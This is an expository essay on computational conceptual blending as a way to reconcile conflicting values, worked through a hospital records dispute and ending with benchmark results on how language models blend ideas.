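Finally, the program takes one version of each input, computes their colimit, and passes the result to theorem provers that look for contradictions. It tries the least general versions first and stops when it finds a consistent combination, on the reasoning that less generalising preserves more of the inputs. It also scores the blends, partly by their priorities. No program can decide for every set of axioms in this logic whether it contains a contradiction, so the test may not always finish, though this is rarely a problem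 for short lists of axioms.

Eppe and colleagues demonstrated the program in mathematics and music. In the mathematical example, a slow and a quick way of reversing a list always give the same result. Proving this is hard without first proving a more general statement, which usually takes an expert to find. The researchers gave the program a theory of lists and a theory of whole numbers, which already included the corresponding statement for sums. The program matched reversing with summing and joining lists with adding, and the best blend was a theory of lists that included the missing statement.

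The program blended two ways of ending a musical phrase, the perfect cadence (G7 to C) and the Phrygian cadence (B flat minor to C). The top-scoring result, D flat 7 to C, is known in jazz as the tritone substitution, which jazz musicians invented decades after the other two. The program also reproduced the opening of John Coltrane's *Giant Steps* by blending chord progressions with the mathematics of cyclic groups, which describe counting round a clock face. Other blends gave progressions that Eppe and colleagues had not seen in any composition.

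These results are impressive, though in most of them the system rediscovers something the researchers already knew, from inputs they wrote and prioritised themselves. Eppe and colleagues say the examples are "by no means close to a solid empirical evaluation". Blending chords also doesn't test whether people would accept losing part of what they value.

Their 2018 survey of other blending systems covers programs for metaphor, poetry and mathematics, among other things, but lists none that works on moral or political values. *Blending under deconstruction* (Confalonieri and Kutz, 2019) describes a way of judging blends by whether they promote an audience's values, but its examples of values are qualities such as the tone and rhythm of a piece of music.

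### Six statements, four consistent sets

The records dispute is small enough to work through by hand. The privacy party wanted no outsider to read an identifiable record without consent (p1, priority 3), no study to use a withdrawn record (p2, priority 2) and records to stay in the hospital (p3, priority 1). The research party wanted every study to draw on every patient's record (r1, priority 3), others to be able to recheck the results (r2, priority 2) and researchers to hold copies of the records (r3, priority 1).

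Any withdrawal causes a conflict between r1 and p2. Two other conflicts involve r3. If researchers hold copies, the records have left the hospital, which violates p3, and outsiders can read about patients who refused consent, which violates p1. Nothing conflicts with r2.

The removal order that Eppe and colleagues use is a poor fit here. It always removes low priorities first, so the program cannot drop the rule about withdrawn records (p2) without having already dropped the rule that records stay in the hospital (p3). The program finds no consistent combination until it has made three removals, when it finds {p1, r1, r2}, {r1, r2, r3} and {p1, p2, p3}. In the last two, one party gets everything on its list and the other gets nothing. The first keeps each party's top priority but unnecessarily loses p3, which conflicts with nothing in it. Eppe and colleagues adopted the order to keep the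 search short, and suggest that one could relax it.

Martinez, Abdel-Fattah and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Aspects of Theory Blending*, describe a search that doesn't have this problem. It looks for every *maximal* consistent set of statements, meaning one where adding any other statement would create a contradiction. The search adds statements when a set is consistent and removes them when it isn't, storing the largest consistent sets and the smallest inconsistent ones it has found. Martinez and colleagues prove that it finds all the maximal sets, provided that every consistency check finishes.

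Six statements have 2⁶ = 64 subsets. Thirty of these are consistent, and four of the thirty are maximal:

| Kept | Dropped | Privacy party keeps | Research party keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1, p3, r1, r2 | p2, r3 | 4/6 | 5/6 |
| p1, p2, p3, r2 | r1, r3 | 6/6 | 2/6 |
| r1, r2, r3 | p1, p2, p3 | 0/6 | 6/6 |
| p2, r2, r3 | p1, p3, r1 | 2/6 | 3/6 |

Each fraction shows how many of a party's six priority points the settlement keeps. The settlement {p2, r2, r3} is bad because each party loses its top priority and both would do better under {p1, p3, r1, r2}. It is on the list because maximality requires only that nothing more can be added.

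The top two rows are the serious candidates. Each drops two statements, but they differ in priority points: {p1, p3, r1, r2} loses three and {p1, p2, p3, r2} loses four. {p1, p3, r1, r2} is also the only one of the four that keeps both p1 and r1, the statements the parties claimed as essential. But it ignores withdrawals completely, so a patient who has asked to be left out stays in every study. That is a lot to ask of a party that gave p2 two of its six points.

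### Weakening a statement instead of dropping it

Dropping p2 is wasteful if a less demanding version would fit. *Weakening* replaces a statement with such a version. Confalonieri and Kutz explain how to weaken statements of the form "every C is a D" by making D more general or C more specific. For example, "every house is on land" can become "every house is on some medium". A consistent set of background statements supplies the more general and more specific terms.

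Their repair procedure finds the smallest conflicting groups of statements, picks a statement that appears in many of them, and puts a weaker version in its place. It repeats this until no contradiction is left. In the records dispute the conflicting groups are {r3, p1}, {r3, p3} and {r1, p2}, so the procedure would start with r3. "Researchers hold copies of the records" might become

- r3′: Researchers hold copies of data derived from the records.

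A table of totals satisfies r3′ without taking any record out of the hospital, so two of the three conflicts are gone. In the remaining conflict, p2 and r1 appear once each, and the procedure could pick either. Suppose it picks p2 and narrows it to future studies:

- p2′: No study that starts after a patient withdraws uses that patient's record.

Studies already under way can now keep the data they began with. This is a real concession to the researchers, but it does not remove the contradiction. Next year's studies would still have to leave out anyone who withdrew this year, and r1 demands every patient in every study. The procedure has to go round again, and this time it might weaken r1:

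- r1′: Every study draws on the record of every patient who had not withdrawn when it started.

The set {p1, p2′, p3, r1′, r2, r3′} is consistent and keeps at least part of each of the six original statements. The parties would have to judge whether it keeps enough of each. Researchers who would continue a study after one patient in a thousand had withdrawn would probably accept r1′. But p2′ does not help a patient who withdraws because of a particular study that is already running.

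The procedure also depends on luck, because a different choice at any step can lead to a different settlement. Porello, Kutz and colleagues developed a version that lets the people involved make the choices. As Confalonieri and Kutz describe it, each participant submits a list of statements in order of preference. They take turns adding their favourite remaining statement to a common set. If a statement contradicts what is already there, the program weakens it until it fits.

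In their example, three experts build a houseboat from 16 statements, and the order in which the statements are entered determines what kind of thing they get. The only conflict comes in the sixth round, when "boats are only on water" contradicts the earlier entry "houses are only on land". The later statement gives way, and the result is a movable house on land. When Confalonieri and Kutz repaired the same contradiction without turns, they weakened the statement about houses and got a floating house.

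In the records example, the privacy party enters p1 and the research party enters r1. The privacy party then offers p2, which clashes with r1, and the program weakens only the newer of the two. Limiting p2 to future studies doesn't remove the clash, so the program goes on weakening p2 until it no longer keeps any record out of any study. The same happens if the research party starts, because r1 is its first choice and p2 is only the privacy party's second. If the privacy party had ranked p2 first and started, the program would have weakened r1 instead.

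Confalonieri and Kutz can guarantee that the procedure ends because every statement can be weakened to a trivially true one in a finite number of steps. In a dispute over values, this means the program can weaken a party's commitment until it requires nothing and still count it as included. A mediator could prevent this by marking some statements that the program may not weaken, or may weaken only to a version the party has approved. The procedure could then fail to find a settlement, but the mediator would know that it had failed.

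Another branch of logic, *belief merging*, also combines the statements of several agents. It considers every situation that fits some fixed constraints, measures how far each one is from what each agent believes, and selects the closest. Suppose distance is the number of statements a party loses. Each party then loses one statement under {p1, p3, r1, r2}, while under {p1, p2, p3, r2} the research party loses two and the privacy party none. The two options tie if the rule adds up the losses, but {p1, p3, r1, r2} wins if the rule minimises the largest loss, even without priorities. Merging is therefore useful for choosing between settlements, but it only picks from situations that the parties' existing vocabulary can describe. It doesn't look for a more general idea behind a statement, as the step from r3 to r3′ did. It is also usually applied to disagreements about facts. When two witnesses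 disagree about the colour of a car, at least one of them is wrong, and staying close to both is a sensible way to guess the truth. But the privacy party isn't mistaken about anything when it objects to strangers reading medical records.

### From conditions to an arrangement

Suppose the parties prefer {p1, p3, r1, r2}, with or without a weakened rule on withdrawals. They now have a list of conditions but don't know how to meet them. They still have to work out how a study can draw on every record if the records stay in the hospital and no outsider reads them.

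One answer resembles OpenSAFELY. Each hospital runs the researchers' program on its own records and shares only the totals. If one hospital reports 20 cases among 400 patients and another reports 45 among 600, the researchers learn that 65 of the 1,000 patients have the disease without seeing any individual records. Other scientists can recheck the result by sending the same program again. This arrangement meets all four conditions.

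None of it follows from the six statements. It depends on knowing that a program can count things without anyone looking at them, and that totals from separate hospitals can be added together. It also takes some experience to see that a total of one, for a rare disease in a small town, may reveal to the neighbours exactly who is ill. Hospitals can deal with this risk by withholding very small numbers, but that too is knowledge from outside the dispute.

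The theorem prover approved the set without any of this. It found no contradiction, because no axiom connected drawing on a record with reading it. Consistency is much weaker than feasibility, so the prover would also have approved a demand that studies cover every patient and that nobody in the hospital ever switch on a computer, unless an axiom stated that such studies need computers.

The mathematics supports the same conclusion. A colimit contains what is in its inputs and nothing more, so it cannot contain the travelling program if neither party mentioned one. It leaves out the step Fauconnier and Turner call completion, in which people add what they know about similar situations. Diaconescu (2017) reports in *3/2-Institutions* that researchers have not settled whether a blend should be a colimit at all.

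A blending program could do some of this if it had the right material, such as a theory of the national census, in which an office uses everybody's form, shows the forms to nobody outside and publishes totals. By matching forms with records, the program might transfer this arrangement, much as it transferred the stepping stone from numbers to lists. But a person would already have done the clever part by thinking of the census.

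Hedblom, Righetti and Kutz run into this difficulty in *Deciphering The Cookie Monster* with a character from *Sesame Street*. Cookies and monsters have nothing obvious in common. They can be linked once the monster is treated as a living being and the cookie as food, because the background theory the researchers had written included the fact that living beings eat food. They observe that computers have to rely on the information people give them, and that working out which features matter enough to carry over remains one of the biggest challenges. Language models are an obvious place to look for such background, since their training text covers censuses and a great deal else.

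Missing knowledge leaves a program with conditions it can't turn into a plan, but a badly chosen word can do more damage because it removes the solution before the search begins. Bundy notes in *The Use of Reformation to Repair Faulty Analogical Blends* that blending "house" and "boat" gives a houseboat if one aligns the boat with the house, and a boathouse if one aligns it with the occupant. The modeller of the records dispute faces a similar choice. If the modeller treats "drawing on" a record as a case of "reading" it, r1 has outsiders reading the records of patients who refused consent, which contradicts p1.

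With that one extra conflict there are still four maximal sets, three of them unchanged. The fourth shrinks from {p1, p3, r1, r2} to {p3, r1, r2}, which leaves the privacy party with one point out of six. No consistent set now contains both p1 and r1, so a mediator who trusted the program would conclude that the parties' essentials are incompatible and that the only decision left is which party should lose.

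This can happen even to a careful modeller, because blending programs search for mergers of this kind. The houseboat works because the program treats living in a house and riding in a boat as one relation. Eppe and colleagues' program matches high-priority elements first and rewards blends that merge more of them. Here p1 and r1 have the highest priorities on the list, so their verbs would be among the first candidates for merging.

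Martinez and colleagues describe how to undo a match that causes problems. One of their examples blends the whole numbers from 1 upwards with the fractions from 0 upwards. Each has a smallest element, so the program matches 1 with 0. This causes a contradiction, because adding 1 to a number makes it larger and adding 0 does not. If none of the resulting blends satisfies the user, the program can separate 0 and 1 again, so that both facts about addition can hold. It could likewise separate "drawing on" from "reading" and recover the lost settlement.

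The program can only undo matches between symbols that were separate in the inputs, though. If both parties argue about "access" to records and the modeller writes "access" in both lists, the program has only one symbol and no match to undo.

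## Scoring candidate blends

The six statements of the records dispute gave four maximal consistent sets, and a longer list could give thousands. Nobody can discuss thousands of sets with the parties, so a program has to rank them and set the poor ones aside. A consistent blend can still be poor. For example, house and boat combine without contradiction into a cargo vessel with a house as its passenger, a blend that Eppe and colleagues call "not very convincing".

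Most ranking methods are based on Fauconnier and Turner's guidelines for telling good blends from bad ones. A ranking of compromises also has to account for whether each one preserves what each party cares about most, and only some of the guidelines help with that.

### The optimality principles

Fauconnier and Turner call their guidelines *optimality principles*. Several begin with "other things being equal", because a blend that does better on one often does worse on another.

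| Principle | A blend is better if |
|---|---|
| Topology | its elements have the same relations as their counterparts in the inputs |
| Web | its links to the inputs still hold when people reason with the blend |
| Unpacking | someone who sees only the blend can reconstruct the inputs |
| Relevance | each element has a reason to be there |
| Integration | people can handle it as a single unit |
| Vital relations | it keeps and tightens links such as cause, time and identity |
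| Pattern completion | a familiar pattern fills its gaps |

The top four rows bear on essentials. Topology rules out a settlement that keeps a party's terms but changes how they relate. For example, if the privacy party wants the patient to consent, a settlement that lets the hospital consent on the patient's behalf still mentions a patient, a record and consent, but the hospital gives the consent instead of the patient. Web matters when circumstances change. If a patient withdraws consent, the settlement should treat the record differently from then on, as the party's own rule would.

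Unpacking measures whether a stranger could work out from the agreement what each side wanted, which can also be tested on real readers. But an agreement can pass this test even when one party has lost. A clause that allows studies to use records "even if the patient has withdrawn" makes p2's requirement obvious while overriding it. Relevance depends on the purpose of the blend. In a houseboat, "living in" is relevant and the number of rooms may not be, but a program can't identify p1 and r1 as relevant to a settlement unless someone includes them in the purpose.

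Integration and vital relations mostly favor neat blends. In the boat race, the blend removes the 140 years between the two voyages, which makes it easy to think about. A settlement can become simpler in the same way by dropping an awkward commitment. "Every study uses every record" is easier to handle as a unit than the same rule with an exception for people who withdrew, but p2 requires that exception. Integration also counts against letting the parties go separate ways. If Follett and the other reader had sat in different rooms, both would have been comfortable, but the result would have been two scenes side by side.

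Pattern completion might help by bringing in the census, and with it the idea of publishing totals, or it might hurt by filling a gap with a familiar practice that one party detests.

### Counting what a blend keeps

In *Optimality Principles for Conceptual Blending* (2003), Francisco Pereira and Amílcar Cardoso proposed a way to compute eight principles, counting vital relations as two. Their system, Divago, measures each principle and derives a single value from the results. It uses this value to steer a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies its candidates and keeps the best. In *Um Modelo Computacional de Criatividade* (2004), Pereira ran the principles separately and in combination on classic examples of blending.

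Eppe and colleagues use three quantities instead of eight. An inconsistent blend scores 0. For any other:

score = information + compression − imbalance

*Information* is the sum of the priorities of all elements in the blend. If an element comes from both inputs, its priority in the blend is the sum of its priorities in the inputs. *Compression* is the same sum, but with each priority multiplied by the fraction of the inputs that contributed the element. With two inputs, a shared element counts in full and any other counts half. *Imbalance* is half the difference between the amounts of information the two inputs contribute.

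If each statement in the records dispute counts as one element, the four maximal sets get these scores:

| Kept | Information | Compression | Imbalance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1, p3, r1, r2 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 13 |
| p1, p2, p3, r2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| p2, r2, r3 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 7 |
| r1, r2, r3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The only set that keeps both p1 and r1 scores highest, which is encouraging. But the formula doesn't account for what each party considers essential. The set {p1, p2, p3, r2} comes second, even though the research party would reject it outright because it lacks r1.

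Compression causes a worse problem when the vocabulary also has priorities. In their chord example, Eppe and colleagues give each chord a priority of 10 and the statements about it priorities from 1 to 5. Suppose the verbs "read" and "draw on" each have a priority of 5. If the program keeps them apart, {p1, p3, r1, r2} scores 28. If it merges them, the shared verb adds 10 to information and another 10 to compression, and {p1, p2, p3, r2} scores 30. This is the same merger that made p1 and r1 look incompatible. The program would now rank a settlement without r1 first because merging the verbs raised its compression score.

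The weights are also a matter of taste. Eppe and colleagues add the priorities of merged elements because, in their experiments, taking the larger one gave compression too little weight and multiplying them gave it too much. They halve the penalty for imbalance because the full penalty was less useful. These are sensible choices for a program that works with chords, but they give no reason to think the same weights suit a dispute.

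A formula can be stricter about balance. Kaliakatsos-Papakostas, Confalonieri and colleagues (2016), in *An Argument-based Creative Assistant for Harmonic Blending*, describe a tool that blends chord changes from two musical styles. A music expert first answers up to nine questions about which features matter, such as whether semitone steps are important. The program then measures *a*, how much a blend shares with the two inputs on those features, and *s*, how evenly the sharing is divided, from 0 for a blend that resembles only one input to 1 for perfect balance. It combines them as

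rate = *a* × *s* / (*a* + *s*)

A total victory for one side therefore gets 0, however much that side keeps. The drawback is that the rating can never exceed *s*, so keeping more adds little once *a* is large. With priority points in place of musical features, a settlement that leaves each party two of its six points has *a* = 4 and *s* = 1, and rates 0.80. One that keeps nine of the twelve points with a balance of 0.8 rates only 0.73, even though both parties could be better off under it.

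### Coherence

These formulas count what a blend keeps. Another approach asks how well the blend fits with everything else that people accept. It comes from the philosopher Paul Thagard, who treats coherence as a puzzle about a graph. Each point in the graph is a piece of information. A positive line joins two points that support each other, and a negative line joins two that clash. The task is to sort the points into accepted and rejected. A sorting satisfies a positive line if it puts both ends on the same side and a negative line if it separates them. Its coherence is

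κ = (total strength of the satisfied lines) / (number of lines)

*Coherent Concept Invention*, by Schorlemmer, Confalonieri and Plaza, applies this to blends written in a description logic, a formal language for defining concepts by their properties. Two concepts cohere if the definitions make one a kind of the other, and they clash if the definitions make them mutually exclusive, like land and water. Every line in the graph has strength 1, so κ is the proportion of lines satisfied. The program draws a graph for each candidate blend and the background knowledge, finds the best sorting, and ranks the blends by κ. Combining house and boat directly gives a κ of 0.84. Generalising "on land" to "on some medium" removes a clash and raises κ to 0.90.

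One can adapt the method to the records dispute by adding a point for the settlement and joining it to all six statements with positive lines. Negative lines mark the three conflicts, between r1 and p2, r3 and p1, and r3 and p3. Three sortings tie for best, each satisfying seven of the nine lines, a κ of 0.78. All three reject r3. One also rejects p2, another also rejects r1, and the third accepts both, although they contradict each other. The method therefore gives the same score for losing an essential, losing something less important and ignoring the contradiction.

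Thagard's framework can fix this by letting lines differ in strength. If the line from the settlement to each statement has a strength of one third of that statement's priority, the best sorting rejects r3 and p2 and keeps {p1, p3, r1, r2}. Schorlemmer and colleagues saw no obvious way to derive such strengths from their simple logic, but in a dispute the parties have already supplied them through their priorities.

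A harder problem to fix is that coherence doesn't reward content. A settlement that contains only r2, the rechecking of results, satisfies its one line and gets a perfect 1 in the unweighted version, because it has almost no content that could clash. Accepting every point also gives the same κ as rejecting every point, since both put all the points on one side. Schorlemmer and colleagues call their work a first attempt and leave open how to interpret the accepted and rejected sets. For a mediator, the graph is probably more useful than the number, because it shows where the clashes are.

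### Arguing over a blend

The parties also can't argue with a number. If the program scores a settlement at 13, the privacy party can object to something the settlement would do, but not to the 13 itself. Confalonieri, Corneli and colleagues, in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Concept Blends in Combinatorial Creativity*, propose judging blends by such objections and the replies to them.

Their examples are computer icons. A designer combines a magnifying glass with a page to mean "preview page". A critic objects that the icon could also mean "find in page". The designer replies that the other icons in the set use the magnifying glass for previews. Nobody attacks this reply, so it defeats the objection, and the designer's interpretation stands. The designer could also have conceded a little and said that the icon means "preview" only if the page has text.

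Both responses come from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who described how mathematicians faced with a counterexample may abandon a claim, restrict it, or argue that the counterexample isn't really one. For settlements, restricting a claim is often useful because the objection improves the proposal. Explaining a counterexample away is riskier. Researchers could answer p2 by saying that adding a withdrawn record to a total does not count as "using" it, but that would remove the objection by changing the meaning of the privacy party's word. Confalonieri and colleagues had not yet implemented their scheme, and in their examples the outcome does not depend on the audience.

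*Value-based Argumentation*, by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, sets out in full a framework in which each argument promotes a value and an *audience* is a ranking of the values. An attack defeats an argument unless the audience ranks the value of the attacked argument above the attacker's. For example, buying a car would leave Sarah unable to afford a holiday, but that fact doesn't defeat the case for the holiday if she cares more about holidays than cars. Arguments about facts promote the value of truth, which every audience must rank highest, so that nobody can dismiss a fact because they dislike it.

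In one arrangement, hospitals run the researchers' programs on every record, ignoring withdrawals, and share only totals. This arrangement meets {p1, p3, r1, r2}.

| | Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adopt it, because studies will cover every patient | Complete evidence | |
| B | Reject it, because studies will use the records of people who withdrew | Patients' control | A |
| C | Reject it, because a very small total could identify a patient | Confidentiality | A |
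| D | Hospitals will withhold very small totals | Truth | C |

D defeats C for everyone, so the verdict depends on B. An audience of researchers that ranks complete evidence above patients' control accepts A. An audience of patients with the opposite ranking finds that B defeats A and rejects the arrangement. Both audiences agree on the facts and accept B as a sound point, but the researchers don't think it is decisive.

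Atkinson and Bench-Capon call an argument *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it and *subjectively acceptable* if at least one does. Here B and D are objectively acceptable and A is only subjectively acceptable. If truth is always ranked first, the other three values can be ranked in six ways, and A is accepted under three of them. Working out which arguments are accepted is fast for a single ranking. But the number of rankings grows rapidly with the number of values, and deciding whether any audience could accept an argument is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

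Suppose the parties now try a restriction, replacing r1 with the weaker r1′, so that each study leaves out anyone who withdrew before it started. That fact defeats B, and both audiences accept A. Then someone points out that a study already under way will keep the records of people who withdraw later. This is a new argument based on patients' control, and the patients reject the arrangement again. The exchange has at least narrowed the dispute to people who withdraw during a study.

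Unlike in a sum, small gains in this method cannot add up to outweigh a loss. Ten more arguments from complete evidence would not make A acceptable to the patients. This resembles how people treat sacred values, and it protects an essential better than any of the formulas above. It can also be too strict, because one withdrawn record among a million defeats A just as a hundred thousand would. The result also depends on which arguments someone thinks of. If nobody mentions withdrawal, both audiences approve the original arrangement.

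### Whether the principles are needed

Researchers who build these systems disagree about the optimality principles. A 2016 conference paper, *Optimality Principles in Computational Approaches to Conceptual Blending*, is subtitled "Do We Need Them (at) All?" Confalonieri and colleagues had already judged the principles "too underspecified to be used as computational measures", and doubted that other numerical measures would be enough to judge creative work. Schorlemmer and colleagues also found the principles hard to compute, and turned to coherence instead.

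The reply is that a program needs some way to choose among blends. Kaliakatsos-Papakostas and colleagues call the principles "a necessary aspect of conceptual blending" because they separate the interesting blends from the many possible ones. They say any filter should reject a blend that merely copies an input, as well as one that keeps the generic space but takes everything else from outside both inputs. Eppe and colleagues accept that the principles are vague and were never meant as rigid rules, but argue that anyone who wants a computer to blend ideas must formalise them in some way.

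The reply gives a good reason to have a filter, but not to choose this one, since settlements can be tested more directly. Confalonieri and Kutz describe systems in which the user lists *consequence requirements*, statements that must follow from a blend, and constraints that rule out others. If p1 and r1 were listed as requirements, these essentials would not be part of the summed score, and the scores would rank only the blends that pass. Topology and web would still help catch a settlement that technically satisfies p1 but has lost its connection to the patient's own decision.

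Even then, the scores rank settlements only as the model describes them. Someone still has to judge the settlement itself, as a music expert judges the final result in the chord-blending tool of Kaliakatsos-Papakostas and colleagues. If the statements and priorities are right, a high score can show that a settlement is consistent, keeps most of what the parties listed and treats them fairly evenly, which is a good reason to show it to them early. But suppose two companies offer to run the same programs on the same records under the same rules, and one of them leaked patients' data last year. Every formula here would give their proposals identical scores, but the privacy party might well accept one and refuse the other.

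## How well language models blend ideas

Language models have the background knowledge that logic-based blending programs lack, but this doesn't guarantee that they can find what two ideas have in common and build something new on it.

*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) describes KOMBINE, the first large test of how well language models and people blend ideas. The 2026 version covers 75 people and 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

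### The task

The researchers randomly paired items from different fields, using a list of 283 well-known things such as bacteria, Adam Smith and the mattress. For each pair, a model first named the generic space, or the structure the two items share, in a single phrase. It then described one new concept in four to six short statements and tagged each statement as coming from the first item, the second, both or neither.

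The instructions included a worked example that blends an organism with a machine to get a cyborg. Its generic space is a working system whose parts can fail and be replaced.

| Statement about the cyborg | Source |
|---|---|
| It can die | Organism |
| It has components | Machine |
| It regulates itself through feedback | Both |
| It replaces components without waiting to heal | Neither |

The third statement draws on both inputs because organisms and machines with a control system both keep themselves stable. The fourth is emergent structure because it describes neither input. An organism has to heal after losing a part, and a machine has no tissue to heal.

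In this test, a blend is *single-scope* if no statement draws on both inputs and the description only lists features of each. It is *double-scope* if at least one statement draws on both, and *double-scope emergent* if another is also true only of the blend. Fauconnier and Turner instead distinguished single-scope from double-scope blends by whether the blend keeps one organising frame or two. Under the KOMBINE rule, one shared property is enough to make a blend double-scope, even if it drops everything else important about one of the inputs.

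A panel of three language models judged whether the generic space was specific and fitted both inputs, whether the new concept was coherent, and which kind of blend it was. To estimate surprise and originality, a separate program measured how far each answer was from the inputs and from other models' answers. A blend with an invalid generic space scored zero on everything.

### Where models fail

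On average, the models found a valid generic space 43.4% of the time, compared with 12.8% for people. The best models did far better than that average.

| | Valid generic space | Valid generic space and coherent blend | Overall blending score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.3% | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 83.3% | 59.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.3% | 70.0% | 56.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.7% | 56.7% | 43.3% |
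| GPT-4o mini | 16.7% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| People | 12.8% | 7.7% | 7.4% |
| phi-4 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 4.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score of 64.8% is an average of six measures, not the share of its blends that worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro found valid generic spaces as often as GPT-5.6 Sol but came second, mainly because its blends integrated the two inputs less fully.

The second column of figures is almost the same as the first for every model. Once a model had a valid generic space, it described a coherent concept 97.1% of the time. Schapiro and colleagues call this an abstraction bottleneck, because nearly all the difficulty is in finding what the inputs share. People had trouble with both steps, and only about 60% of their valid generic spaces led to a coherent blend (7.7 divided by 12.8).

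One of the hardest pairs was photosynthesis and bread. Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a common structure of porous carbohydrate material whose air pockets come from living gas exchange. This describes bread well, since yeast gives off the gas that makes the holes, but gas exchange doesn't make the air spaces in leaves, so the structure fits only one of the inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol made the subtler mistake of proposing a generic space in which gas spaces control the conversion of energy. The gas spaces in bread are a result of what the yeast does and don't control anything.

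Among the leading models, only Claude Opus 4.6 gave an answer that the judges accepted, in which an activating agent makes an inert substance "rise into a structured energy rich product". Even this answer is doubtful, because dough literally rises but the carbon dioxide and water that a plant turns into sugar rise only figuratively. The judges may have accepted it because "rise" can describe both processes, much as "access" in the records dispute meant both reading a record and drawing on it.

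Models did better on KOMBINE's other two tasks. They produced a valid analogy 53.4% of the time and a factually correct chain of associations between two things 59.0% of the time. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that an analogy is easier because it describes one thing using structure the other already has, while a generic space needs a new description that fits both. This difference would matter to a mediator. Explaining the privacy party's concern in the research party's language is closer to an analogy, so a model could do it well without finding any common ground.

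### How far to trust the scores

All the models' success rates are multiples of one thirtieth, so each model seems to have blended only about 30 pairs. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is then only three pairs, which could easily be chance. The gap between either of them and GPT-4o mini is much too large to be chance.

The judges' reliability is a bigger worry. One of the researchers rated 30 blends and 30 analogies without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel's majority on 66% of the individual judgments and on 75% of those where all three models were unanimous. Most of the judgments were yes or no, so random guessing would have matched about half of them. The ranking of models hardly changes when only unanimous items count, but if the panel is systematically too strict or too lenient about generic spaces, the true average could still be well above or below 43.4%.

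The human score of 12.8% is even harder to interpret. It can hardly be the rate at which people blend ideas, since Fauconnier and Turner hold that people do this all the time in ordinary speech. The participants were adults recruited online. After one worked example and an easy warm-up, combining breakfast with lunch, they had to name an abstract structure and then sort statements by origin. Any pair they skipped counted as zero. The score therefore partly reflects their patience with an unfamiliar form, and Schapiro and colleagues acknowledge that scientists or artists might do better.

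### Other comparisons with people

People came out ahead in an earlier test with simpler material. Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?*, studied short noun phrases. A peeled apple is white, although neither "peeled" nor "apple" suggests whiteness, so whiteness is emergent. They measured this as

emergence = (fit of the property to the phrase) − (fit to whichever word suits it better)

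with zero as the minimum. Suppose "white" fits "peeled apple" at 0.9, "apple" at 0.3 and "peeled" at 0.2. The emergence is then 0.6, or 60 on the scale of 100 that the researchers use.

People scored 49.2 at naming an emergent property of a phrase, and o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, scored 43.5. At inventing a phrase with a given emergent property, people scored 38.0 and o1 scored 32.6. The models tended to offer properties that one of the words already had. For example, an apple on a toothpick is "delicious" because any apple is, while "unstable" is true only of the combination.

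The comparison somewhat favored the students. Up to three of them answered each test sheet and the researchers reported the best result, while o1's figures are averages over single attempts. With the best of five attempts counted, o1 scored 60.9 and 49.7, higher than the students on both tasks. So o1 could often produce a good blend in five attempts, but something else had to pick it out.

GPT-4o, another 2024 model, had more trouble telling emergent properties from inherited ones when Song and colleagues asked it where properties came from. It identified the right type 56.4% of the time, compared with 81% for people, and labelled 59.6% of inherited properties as emergent. A mediator's assistant with the same weakness might present one party's existing demand as a new idea that belongs to both. Newer models probably make this mistake less often, but KOMBINE doesn't show whether they do, because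 its judges ignored wrongly tagged statements as long as the blend had enough correct ones.

Models seem better at recognising a common structure in a finished blend than at inventing one. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Inducing Combinational Creativity in Vision-Language Models*, tested this on 666 images in which artists had merged two objects. GPT-4o correctly chose the attributes that linked the objects 74.2% of the time, compared with 69.9% for average people, but experts were better at explaining what an image meant. For an image that replaced sticks of dynamite with cans of soda, an average participant wrote "A taste explosion", while an expert read it as a warning that too much soda slowly destroys your health.

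In a second experiment, Peng and colleagues had models produce their own images, and the results improved when the model first had to state what the two objects shared. This fits the KOMBINE finding that most of the difficulty is in that step. An easy precaution may be to make a model state the common principle before it proposes any arrangement.

Lynn (2026), in *Conceptual blending in humans and language models*, argues that people and models blend ideas differently in a way that scores like these do not capture. People blend for a purpose. Someone who has to change a lightbulb sees a chair as a stepstool, because the chair's height and firmness matter for that goal and its upholstery doesn't. The person then climbs up and finds out whether the idea works. A model's goals come from its training and its prompt, and it usually can't test its ideas this way. When its instructions conflict,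 Lynn expects it to choose words that are loosely consistent with all of them and satisfy none, so that its answers "feel like generic compromises of goals".

That would be a serious fault in a machine that has to reconcile values, but Lynn offers only a conceptual argument and a toy program, with no experiment on language models. KOMBINE is not a good test either, because inputs such as photosynthesis and bread don't conflict, and the instructions warned models that a vacuous common structure such as "both exist" would not count. When models failed, they typically proposed a structure that fitted only one side. A model might still be vague when the inputs conflict and the instructions don't warn against it.

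The point about goals may matter less in a dispute than for someone changing a lightbulb. A mediator has no personal stake in who reads the records and works from the parties' stated needs, which are also all a model has in its prompt. The missing trial is harder to make up for. Sato (2025) warns in *The Way We Prompt* that a model can blend the periodic table with tarot cards into something that looks coherent but has no factual basis. A model could likewise describe a record-protection system that no hospital could run.

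### When models invent the same thing

Asking several models for ideas yields more candidates only if their ideas differ. Schapiro and colleagues counted how often models repeated each other's ideas. They called an invention a repeat if it shared at least two properties with another model's invention for the same pair, and treated two properties as the same if a program that compares meanings rated them as very similar.

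By that measure, 19.9% of the 2,070 inventions were repeats. The rate was 37.3% for blends and 2.6% for inventions based on analogies. For example, when blending opera with documentary film, one model invented a "testimony opera" and another a "docu-opera". Both used archive footage, took their melodies from recorded speech and had singers deliver real testimony. Models from the same company repeated each other 2.3 times as often as models from different companies, although OpenAI's models were an exception.

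The task probably explains part of the difference between blends and analogies. A blend of opera and documentary has to take something from each, and singing and archive footage are obvious choices. In the analogy task, models could choose which concept to carry from one field to the other, so they had more room to differ. The 37.3% is also the share of blends that matched a blend from at least one of 34 other models, so any two particular models would usually match less often.

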